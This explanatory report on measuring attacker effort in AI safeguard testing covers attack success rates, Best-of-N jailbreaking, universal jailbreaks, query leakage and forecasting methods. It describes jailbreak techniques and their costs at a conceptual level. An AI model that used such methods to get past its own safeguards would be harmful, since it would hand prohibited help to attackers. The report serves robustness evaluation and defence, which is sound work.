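# Measuring attacker effort: do robustness tests of AI systems predict real attacks?

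## What attacker effort is and why a robustness score needs it

Companies that build AI systems try to stop people from using them for harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing biological weapons. They and outside evaluators test these protections by attacking them, and usually report the percentage of harmful requests that the system refused or that got through. Attacker effort is everything an attacker spends or needs to get past the protections, including attempts, compute, money, time, skill and access. The percentage is hard to interpret without some statement of that effort.

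OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a typical robustness score. In the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report in the post who or what wrote the attacks, how many tries each one got, how much computing went into them, or whether the attacker could see anything besides the model's replies. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Astra would still refuse 91.5% of requests if the attacker got a second try at each.

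OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, reports a test on a fixed set of prompts. Attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, wrote the prompts under instructions to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI ran them without the filters that surround the model in the released product. Astra scored 91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4 to 94.4%. Sol's interval was 53.9 to 64.1%, so chance does not explain the gap. But because the attackers had targeted the older models, OpenAI says those models' low scores were expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, which is a real check on whether Astra had merely learned one attacker's habits. Still, an attacker who worked on Astra directly would presumably do better, and the test doesn't measure how much better.

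### Safeguards, jailbreaks and success rates

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes system safeguards, which act on someone who is already using the model, from access safeguards, which keep that person out altogether. Refusal training and filters belong to the system group, account bans to the access group. Astra's 91.5% concerns refusal training alone, and results can change sharply with the layers that a tester leaves on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has an example from Astra's successor, which OpenAI released in November. With the outer biological filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Versions with full production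 safeguards refused them all. (OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters.)

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, but a universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the AI Security Institute, described it as a recipe for harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model, rather than for a single toxic remark. A universal jailbreak is much more useful to an attacker with a long project, who has to find it only once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least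 one of five domains. A red team consists of people or programs that look for such weaknesses on behalf of the system's owner or an evaluator.

Red teams commonly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an ASR counts the goals an attacker reached, regardless of how many tries each one took. They found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first method had drawn 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, while the second had drawn only one. If a request has even a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on a single try, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore shows very little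 about which method is better.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. Someone asks two models to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both get an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times as many attempts to break. With a limit of nine, they would have scored 100% and 0%. Each limit gives only one point on a robustness curve, which plots attack success against some measure of attacker effort. (Cryptographers have long called the effort needed to break a system its work factor.) A score can include its limit, as in ASR@10, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within ten attempts. OpenAI does report something like a curve elsewhere in Astra's system card, for attackers that hold a conversation with the model. For a limit of *n* attempts, the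 model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### Five ways to express effort

The query budget is the number of attempts that an attacker can make on the target system or that a test allows. Attempts are easy to count, but some take far more computation than others. In one attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran, a program adjusts a string of characters at the end of the request. Each step tries 128 candidate strings on the model but counts as only one attempt.

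Measuring effort in compute or money puts such different methods on a common scale. Evaluators count arithmetic operations, hours on a chip, or dollars. For example, Timm and colleagues estimated that a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 costs about $58 to find. In OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra, one measured part of the search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the compute that the attacking models used.

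Human time and expertise cover the hours people work on an attack and what they know when they start. Davies reported that his team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another that came out six months later, a gap that the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rounds to 40-fold. He called time a fairly rough metric. One reason to agree is that an hour of a specialist's work can replace a lot of random trial and error. When Timm and colleagues combined known techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks on Grok 4.5, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 (77%) of the 500 combinations that experts guided.

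Expertise also comes in two kinds: skill at manipulating language models and skill in the harmful field itself. Someone who can get forbidden answers from a model may not know how to use them. The AI company Anthropic scores the two skills separately in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, where the harmful field is hacking.

Adaptivity is how far an attack responds to the defence. A static attack sends prompts prepared in advance. An adaptive attack is tailored to the particular defence, either by an attacker who knows its design or by a program that keeps revising the prompt based on the target's responses. The prompts behind the 91.5% were adaptive against the older models they were first aimed at, but static against Astra.

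Access level is what the attacker can see and change. An attacker with black-box access learns only whether the system answered or blocked a request. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can remove the refusal training. Evaluators often have a level of access between these two. For example, the four private firms that tested Astra for OpenAI received feedback that ordinary customers do not get, on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards.

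Attempts, compute, money and hours are quantities, so an evaluator can double them, plot success against them and extrapolate. Access and adaptivity are categories, which can't be doubled. Expertise falls in between, because an evaluator can rank a novice below an expert but has no obvious unit for the distance between them. Older security standards deal with this by awarding points for each factor and adding them into a rating of attack potential. A robustness curve therefore applies to only one combination of categories, such as a novice using static prompts with black-box access. If the attacker obtains the weights, the evaluator needs a new curve and can't infer its height from the old one.

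One kind of effort can also substitute for another. OpenAI's own red team could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which by OpenAI's account made jailbreaks easier to find than from outside. An outsider might need far more GPU-hours to find the same jailbreaks. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues want every ASR to come with a threat model, which states what counts as success, which requests the attacker would make, and what constraints and resources the attacker has.

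### Three extrapolations

Robustness test results matter as forecasts of what will happen outside the test. Forecasting harm from them requires three separate extrapolations: from a small test budget to a larger one, from the test's attackers to real ones, and from a defeated safeguard to actual harm.

The step to a larger budget is partly a matter of arithmetic. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

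$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the case of $p = 0.01$, where the chance of at least one success grows from 1% on one attempt to about 60% after 90. They add that the illustration may fail when requests differ in difficulty. A model that always answers one harmful request in a hundred and never answers the other ninety-nine would have an ASR of 1% after one attempt per request, and still 1% after 90. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish this model from the one that reaches 60%.

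Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per request from Meta's Llama 2 under each of 49 settings, which varied in how random they made the output. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the success rate within 49 tries rose with randomness because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

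Even if an evaluator knows the whole curve out to a million attempts, it describes only the attacker in the test. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks tailored to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found that the defences' failure rates were near zero. More attempts with the original attacks would probably not have revealed this, because Nasr and colleagues changed the method of attack.

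Even two teams of professional testers can get very different results from the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the prompts in OpenAI's cyber test, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it when they ran their 1,500 attacks in July 2026. The results are compatible because the tests had different conditions and counted different things. OpenAI had switched off the outer filters, used prompts that attackers had built to beat GPT models, and counted every failure, while Timm and colleagues counted only attacks that worked across most of a domain. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would think Sol was much less safe than someone who saw only Timm and colleagues' result.

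Real attackers differ from both teams, so the teams' results may overestimate or underestimate the effort a real attack takes. Real attackers lack the privileged view that OpenAI gives its testers, and they risk losing their accounts if they fail too often. But they can choose their target. Timm and colleagues warn that a person refused by one model can try others, in which case what matters is the effort needed to break the weakest model that is good enough for the job. Attackers also learn. Davies said that over two years his team had answered each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he expected this to continue.

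Even a correct forecast of how often real attackers get past the safeguards would not predict harm, partly because a model that does not refuse may not have helped. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

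Even an accurate answer may add nothing. Uplift is how much a system raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with the other tools they have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

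The size of this last gap depends on the models, and it has probably narrowed in cybersecurity. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reported that the leading models of early 2025 complied with most requests for realistic cyber assistance but were only moderately accurate, and it rated the risk from that use as moderate. By September 2026 OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Inaccuracy offers much less protection against a model like that. Harm can also occur without a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who assemble an attack from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products, and attack success rates don't count these attacks.

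## Formal measures of attacker strength

Cryptographers can estimate how much effort it would take to break a good cipher without anyone breaking it. AI developers would like to do the same for their safeguards, and they could borrow several formal measures of attacker strength from older fields. All these measures depend on assumptions about the attacker, and some of those assumptions are badly wrong for jailbreaks.

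### Work factor in cryptography

NIST, the US standards agency, expresses a cipher's work factor in bits and calls it the cipher's security strength. Breaking a cipher with a strength of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would get through all the keys of an 80-bit cipher in two weeks, but would need about 11 trillion years for a 128-bit cipher. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

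These estimates extrapolate well because cryptographers have specified the attack completely. In the simplest case, the attacker tries every key. Each trial takes about the same amount of computation and exactly one key works, so an attacker who has tried a millionth of the keys has a one-in-a-million chance of having found it. A nearly correct key doesn't help, because it turns the message into gibberish that doesn't reveal which digits are wrong. An evaluator can therefore calculate the whole robustness curve without running the attack.

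The calculation can't rule out a better attack, so a strength of 128 bits describes only the best published one. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft guide, warns that an algorithm's security may shrink or disappear as computers and codebreaking methods improve. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once someone finds a method. People trust the 128-bit figure mostly because many capable researchers have spent years looking for a better attack and reporting what they found.

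Very little of this applies to AI safeguards. Nobody knows what share of possible prompts would work as jailbreaks, so nobody can calculate how many attempts an attacker should need. The effort behind an attempt varies from a sentence typed by a novice to a prompt that took thousands of GPU-hours to produce. A failed attempt often gives the attacker a hint for improving the next one, such as a partial answer or a softer refusal. There is also no settled best attack. For the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, a work factor calculated from the original attacks would have been far too high.

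### Common Criteria attack potential

Evaluators of ordinary IT products have long had to rate attacks that they can't reduce to a count of operations. Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of such products. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), has evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 within a day; 1 within a week; 2 within a fortnight; 4 within a month, then 3 more per extra month up to 13 at four months, and 2 more per extra month up to 17 at six; 19 for anything longer |
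| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack ruled out |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points means the attack requires Basic attack potential. The higher levels are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). If a developer claims that a product resists attackers with High potential and the evaluator breaks it with a 21-point attack, the product fails.

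The manual works through the example of guessing someone's PIN at a terminal. Users choose four to six digits, without repeating a digit or using a run such as 7-6-5-4-3. In the worst case the PIN has four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, minus 14 runs, or 5,026. The terminal locks after six failures but resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker can safely make five guesses in that time, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take just under 42 hours. That is between a day and a week, so elapsed time scores 1. A layman with standard equipment and public information can carry out this attack, so those factors score 0.

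Common Criteria gives a total of 1. That total is correct only if access to the terminal is unlimited, but the text describes access as "easy", which would add a point. The manual also describes a total of 1 as below Basic, although its own table lists 0 to 9 as Basic. Neither inconsistency changes the conclusion that the PIN is weak, but they suggest that two careful evaluators could disagree by a point or two.

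A bigger problem is that the scale can give the same score to jailbreaks that take very different amounts of time. Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes and another in more than seven hours. Both jailbreaks score 6 points, despite the 40-fold difference, if each took less than a day from start to finish. This assumes that the team counts as expert and used public information, standard equipment and unlimited access. The scale is almost as coarse for compute. Hundreds of PCs linked over the internet count as specialised equipment, which is worth 4 points, and no equipment can score more than 9.

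Adding the points also implies that an attacker can trade one factor for another at a fixed rate. Common Criteria allows expertise or equipment to substitute for time, but only "in varying degrees", and describes its values as "not mathematically proven". The share of time that expertise saves under this scoring depends on how long the attack takes. An expert who needs a week scores 7 points, the same as a layman who needs two months, so expertise makes the attacker about nine times as fast. But an expert who needs two months scores 13, the same as a layman who needs four, so expertise only doubles the attacker's speed. If expertise multiplied speed by a constant, the points for time would have to rise with the logarithm of time, but from one month onwards they rise nearly in a straight line.

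Very different attackers can also get the same total. A layman who works for more than six months scores 19, and so does a team of experts in several fields that succeeds within a day using a secret the developer shares with only a few people. Both attacks rate as Moderate, although tighter control of the secret would stop the team but not the layman. No level of expertise on the scale can make up for a window of opportunity of "none", as when a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks.

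GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, compares these values with the scheme for smart cards, which uses the same factors but different points. The smart-card scheme rates the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. Taking more than four months scores 6 points for finding an attack and 10 for repeating it. This split would suit universal jailbreaks, which may take a lot of work to find but almost none to reuse. Common Criteria's general table adds the two together, so it can't distinguish a jailbreak that takes a month to find and a minute to reuse from one that takes a month every time.

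Evaluators could measure the exchange rates for AI safeguards instead of having a committee set them. Timm and colleagues have already measured one, for a single set of techniques used against Grok 4.5. In their test, expert guidance produced about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per attack tried as combining techniques at random.

### RAND's operational capacity levels

Attack potential describes what an attack requires, but not who can meet those requirements. RAND, a US research organisation, starts with the attacker instead and defines five levels of operational capacity (OC). It introduced these levels in a 2024 report on the theft of model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of research ideas.

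| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited professional expertise | several days | $1,000 | none |
| OC2 | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major infrastructure; the level also includes insiders |
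| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure built over decades |

The OC levels describe operations rather than attackers, because the same people can put in more or less effort. A skilled hacker's untargeted attacks count as OC1. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their most important operations reach OC5.

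Each level of the ranking has more of every resource than the level below, so the ranking doesn't have to specify how much of one resource makes up for a lack of another. This helps with planning, since a company can decide to defend against crime syndicates without listing every attack they might try. But many attackers fall between levels, such as a lone biologist with $100,000 and no hacking experience, or a disgruntled employee with few resources but a great deal of access. The scale ranks insiders by the defender's effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep them in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

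To forecast what attackers at each level could do, they asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible 44 kinds of attack would be. The experts thought several would work even for OC1 attackers, including the use of exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Low-level attackers could probably carry out some jailbreaks too. Timm and colleagues' jailbreak cost $58, about a seventeenth of an OC1 budget, although a hobbyist would also need the collection of techniques that they started from. An attacker's low level is therefore weak evidence that a particular safeguard will hold, although a high level is still good evidence that an attacker can do difficult things.

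### Size of the change to an input

Machine-learning researchers began with a much narrower measure. Szegedy and colleagues had found that a tiny change to an image, often invisible to a person, could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers then measured the attacker's strength by the size of the change. The attacker receives an image $x$ and may add any change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon.$$

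Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the size of the change, and $p$ determines how to measure that size. With $p = 0$ the size is the number of changed pixels, with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary geometric distance, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel value. A robustness curve shows the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at each value of $\varepsilon$.

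Researchers still use this axis. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of reporting one point on the curve, because the curves of different models can cross. In their tests on a standard set of small images, with distance measured at $p = 2$, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking when $\varepsilon$ changed. The curves also depend on how hard the tester searches for a successful change, so a limit on size means little without a limit on computation. At $p = 1$ (the sum of all the pixel changes), their attacks did at least as well as the standard test suite on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries (passes through the model), and on all 13 with 12,000.

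In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised the more basic objection that real attackers don't have to make small changes. Many papers motivated their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. That attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

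The mathematical measures also poorly reflect what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one by any of these measures. Gilmer and colleagues thought small changes were worth studying for reasons other than security, but they objected that over fifty papers on defences shared this set of rules and that many presented the problem as one of security.

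Their objection seems even stronger for jailbreaks. Someone who asks a model for forbidden help writes the prompt and reads the answer, so there is no bystander to fool. Their closest example is the boxing match, where the viewers are on the attacker's side. A jailbreak can be pages long and look absurd if it gets a useful answer, and the number of words changed from the original request is almost useless as a measure of the attacker's effort.

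### Query complexity

The number of attempts is a more realistic constraint, because a company can limit it. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale. An attacker who queries a classifier on one input learns a little about where its decision boundaries are. After enough queries, the attacker knows how the classifier behaves on every input, and in that respect knows as much as someone who has its weights.

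Głuch and Urbanke define query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can cause at least half as many errors as a white-box attacker could. The attacker must succeed with 99% probability over the random choice of training data. It has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the task and the training method, except the training examples and any random choices made in training. The size limit $\varepsilon$ on changes still applies.

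Their main theorem comes from a counting argument. Suppose that each query gets a yes or a no. Then $q$ queries can produce at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans of attack. If any single plan works against at most a fraction $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced, all the plans together work against at most $2^q s$ of them. To succeed with 99% probability, the attacker therefore needs

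$$q \ge \log_2\frac{0.99}{s}.$$

If no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. This bound is small, but it is proven for every possible attacker, whereas a work factor based on the best known attack could fall if someone finds a better one.

Głuch and Urbanke could calculate strong bounds only for very simple tasks. In one, the classifier must distinguish points on two parallel lines. If it labels each point by its nearest training example, the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of examples, because finding the boundary in one place gives little information about where it lies elsewhere. If it separates the points with a single straight line, the attacker can locate that line with two short searches, however much training data there was. No one has worked out $s$ for a language model, because language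 models are far too complicated. The equivalence at the white-box end is also weaker for them. Someone with the weights can remove the refusal training and run the altered model, which no realistic number of queries to the original would allow.

### Bits leaked per query

A language model's reply usually contains more than a yes or a no. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how much an attacker learns from each reply. They assume the attacker sees a reply $Z$ and wants to learn a hidden property $T$, such as whether an attack will succeed. Their measure is the mutual information $I(Z;T)$, which is how much a reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$ on average. When yes and no are equally likely, a reply that settles the question provides one bit, a hint that is right 56% of the time provides about 0.01 bit, and a hint that is right 68% of the time provides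 about 0.1 bit.

If $I_{\max}$ is the most that any single query can leak, their theorem gives the number of queries $N$ needed to bring the chance of error down to $\varepsilon$ (here a probability, no longer the size of a change) as

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}.$$

For an error of 1%, the numerator is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. The attacker needs roughly 660 queries at 0.01 bit per query and roughly 66 at 0.1 bit per query.

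The formula does not give a strict minimum for jailbreaks. Kaneko and Baldwin treat jailbreak success as a yes-or-no property, which contains at most one bit. A single reply that settled the question would therefore be enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven. The error is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality, the standard result they start from, requires only about 0.92 bit for an evenly balanced question at 1% error, or at least 92 queries at 0.01 bit each. In practice, an attacker can easily succeed with fewer than 660 queries. Going with the majority of about 390 independent hints, each right 56% of the time, gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time. The formula does hold for larger secrets, such as a hidden text with more than about 210 equally likely versions. For jailbreaks, 660 and 66 are better read as orders of magnitude.

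The inverse relationship between leakage and queries still holds after the correction, and experiments support it. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, to obtain jailbreaks, hidden instructions and text that had supposedly been erased from a model. When attackers could see only the answers, they needed about a thousand queries. Adding the probabilities that the model assigned to each word cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen. With adaptive attacks, doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries on every model. With static attacks, which ignore the replies, the relationship mostly disappeared. A weakness of the jailbreak results is that all replies flagged as harmful by a moderation filter were counted as successes, whether or not they would have helped anyone.

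The result suggests why it matters that outside testers of Astra could see blocking decisions at different stages of its safeguards. They learned more from each failure than a customer would, so they probably needed fewer attempts. Defenders can also use the result to calculate how much an attacker could learn before being banned. If a company bans an account after 50 suspicious queries that leak 0.01 bit each, the account's owner learns at most half a bit. But an attacker with 20 accounts can pool what they learn, and information from elsewhere doesn't count against the limit. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum needs one query. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), a summary from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, adds that the calculation offers no protection if the safeguard has a simple oversight, and that response times can also leak information.

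### Checking the assumptions about the attacker

Cryptographers share their results, so they can check whether a published attack is still the best known one. With jailbreaks, developers and criminals both have reasons to keep working methods secret, so an outsider can't tell how close a test came to the best attack. The exchange rates behind attack potential are easier to check. An evaluator can give the same model to novices and experts, with and without extra information, and time their attacks. RAND's levels assume that skill, money and time rise together. Investigators could check this against real intrusions where they know what the attackers spent. Looking at what spammers and pirates do was enough to show that the assumption that attackers make small changes was wrong.

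Query complexity assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. An attacker with less can only do worse, so nobody has to verify how much a real one has. More importantly, the classifier must stay the same between queries, which its owner can confirm, and someone must be able to calculate how often a single plan works, which nobody can do for current language models. The bits-per-query bound has a similar problem, because $I_{\max}$ depends on the most revealing prompt anyone could write, while testers can only estimate leakage from the prompts they try. One unusual prompt that makes the model explain its own filters could leak far more than any of the thousands in the sample.

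Evaluators can check almost any robustness test by comparing a stronger attacker with a weaker one. An attacker with more access or more attempts can always imitate one with less, so it should never do worse. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported better robustness against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, which they call hardness inversion. It means the white-box attack was poor, perhaps because the search got stuck, and the reported robustness is too high. An evaluator who sees the same pattern in a jailbreak test should improve the attack before extrapolating from the curve.

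## Experiments that count attempts

The simplest way to attack an AI system is to keep trying. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, describes an automated version of this attack that takes almost no skill. A program randomly alters the letters and capitalization of a harmful request, sends it to the model, and repeats until one of *N* attempts gets a harmful answer. The program needs only the model's replies, and it doesn't use a failed attempt to improve the next one.

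Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate within *N* attempts, or ASR@N, grew in a regular way on many models. The growth was close to a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}.$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If the line stays straight, a tester can measure the robustness curve at small numbers of attempts and extend it to larger numbers that would be too expensive to test. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ for every combination of attack, model and judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful), so the tester has to measure them each time.

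### Why success grows slowly

A power law is a slightly odd thing to find here. If attempts on a request are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail, $(1-p)^N$, shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. The slower growth comes from averaging over requests that differ in $p$:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - E\left[(1-p)^N\right],$$

where $E$ is the average over all the requests in the test. The easy requests succeed early. After that, the curve depends on how many requests have a $p$ close to zero.

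To turn this into a forecast, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density

$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ just adds $N$ to one of the exponents, so the average is a ratio of two Beta functions:

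$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The approximation is for large $N$, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of unbroken requests by $10^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ therefore means slow growth. (In one passage Feng and colleagues describe a small $\alpha$ as meaning fast growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

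Two hypothetical models both give harmful help on 1% of single attempts. In the first, every request has the same probability of success per attempt, $p = 0.01$. In the second, $p$ varies across requests and follows Beta(0.1, 9.9), which also has a mean of 0.01 but puts most requests far below it.

| Attempts per request | ASR if every request has p = 0.01 | ASR if p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
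| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50% |

An attacker who wants to succeed on 90% of requests needs 230 attempts per request on the uniform model and more than 90 billion on the other.

The Beta formula also explains where the law of Hughes and colleagues comes from and where it might mislead. The two agree when the ASR is close to 100%, with $b$ equal to $\alpha$, but not at lower ASRs. In the Beta example, a power law fitted to the values at 1 and 100 attempts would forecast an ASR of 60% at 10,000 attempts, but the correct value is 50%.

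All of this concerns an attacker who wants an answer to one particular request. A company with millions of users also worries about whether anyone will succeed. If 100 people each make one attempt at a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success is 63% on both models, because each attempt has a 1% chance. Jones and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each query in a small sample is to produce a dangerous behaviour, then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities will grow as the number of queries rises. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method relies on the most vulnerable queries, while ASR@N at large $N$ depends on the most resistant ones, so success at one kind of forecast is weak evidence about the other.

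### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test their forecasting method, SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, which gave them an accurate value of ASR@1000. They then tried to predict that value using only 100 attempts per request. They did this for 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges. One attack randomly altered letters, and the others used language models trained to write jailbreaks.

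SABER estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each request. Its most accurate version starts from the measured ASR at $n$ attempts and extends it:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the Beta example above, 78% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying by $10^{-0.1}$, or 0.79, gives 62% unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The forecast is therefore that 38% will be broken, close to the exact 37%.

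On the real data, SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive method, which assumes that the success rate observed on each request is the true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats every request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. SABER uses results from the other requests to estimate how many of these would succeed with more attempts.

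The average error is small, but nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, an error that makes a model look safer than it is. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. A statistical check rejected the Beta distribution for that combination and two others, though the forecasts for those two were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The test covered a tenfold extrapolation on two fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about a thousandfold extrapolation on a model with several layers of safeguards.

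Accurate forecasts don't require many attempts on each request. With ten attempts at each of 80 requests, Feng and colleagues' forecasts had an average error of about 3 points. Ten times as many attempts reduced the error only to about 2.2 points. An evaluator with a fixed budget often does better by adding requests than by making more attempts at the same ones.

They also turn the curve around. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts per request at which the ASR reaches a target $\tau$, such as 95%:

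$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The number of attempts an attack needs is closer to a work factor than attack success rate (ASR) is, because it measures effort directly. Predictions of the attempts needed for 95% success, based on 200 attempts per request, were 466 where the true value was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223. These predictions are decent, but none extended beyond two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

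Longer predictions could go badly wrong because $\alpha$ appears in the exponent as $1/\alpha$. One of the trained attacks had an ASR of 75% on GPT-4.1 mini after 1,000 attempts, with $\alpha$ at about 0.16. By the formula, reaching 95% would take about 22 million attempts per request, or about 44 million if $\alpha$ were 0.15. An error in $\alpha$ that barely changes the forecast of ASR@1000 can therefore double the predicted number of attempts.

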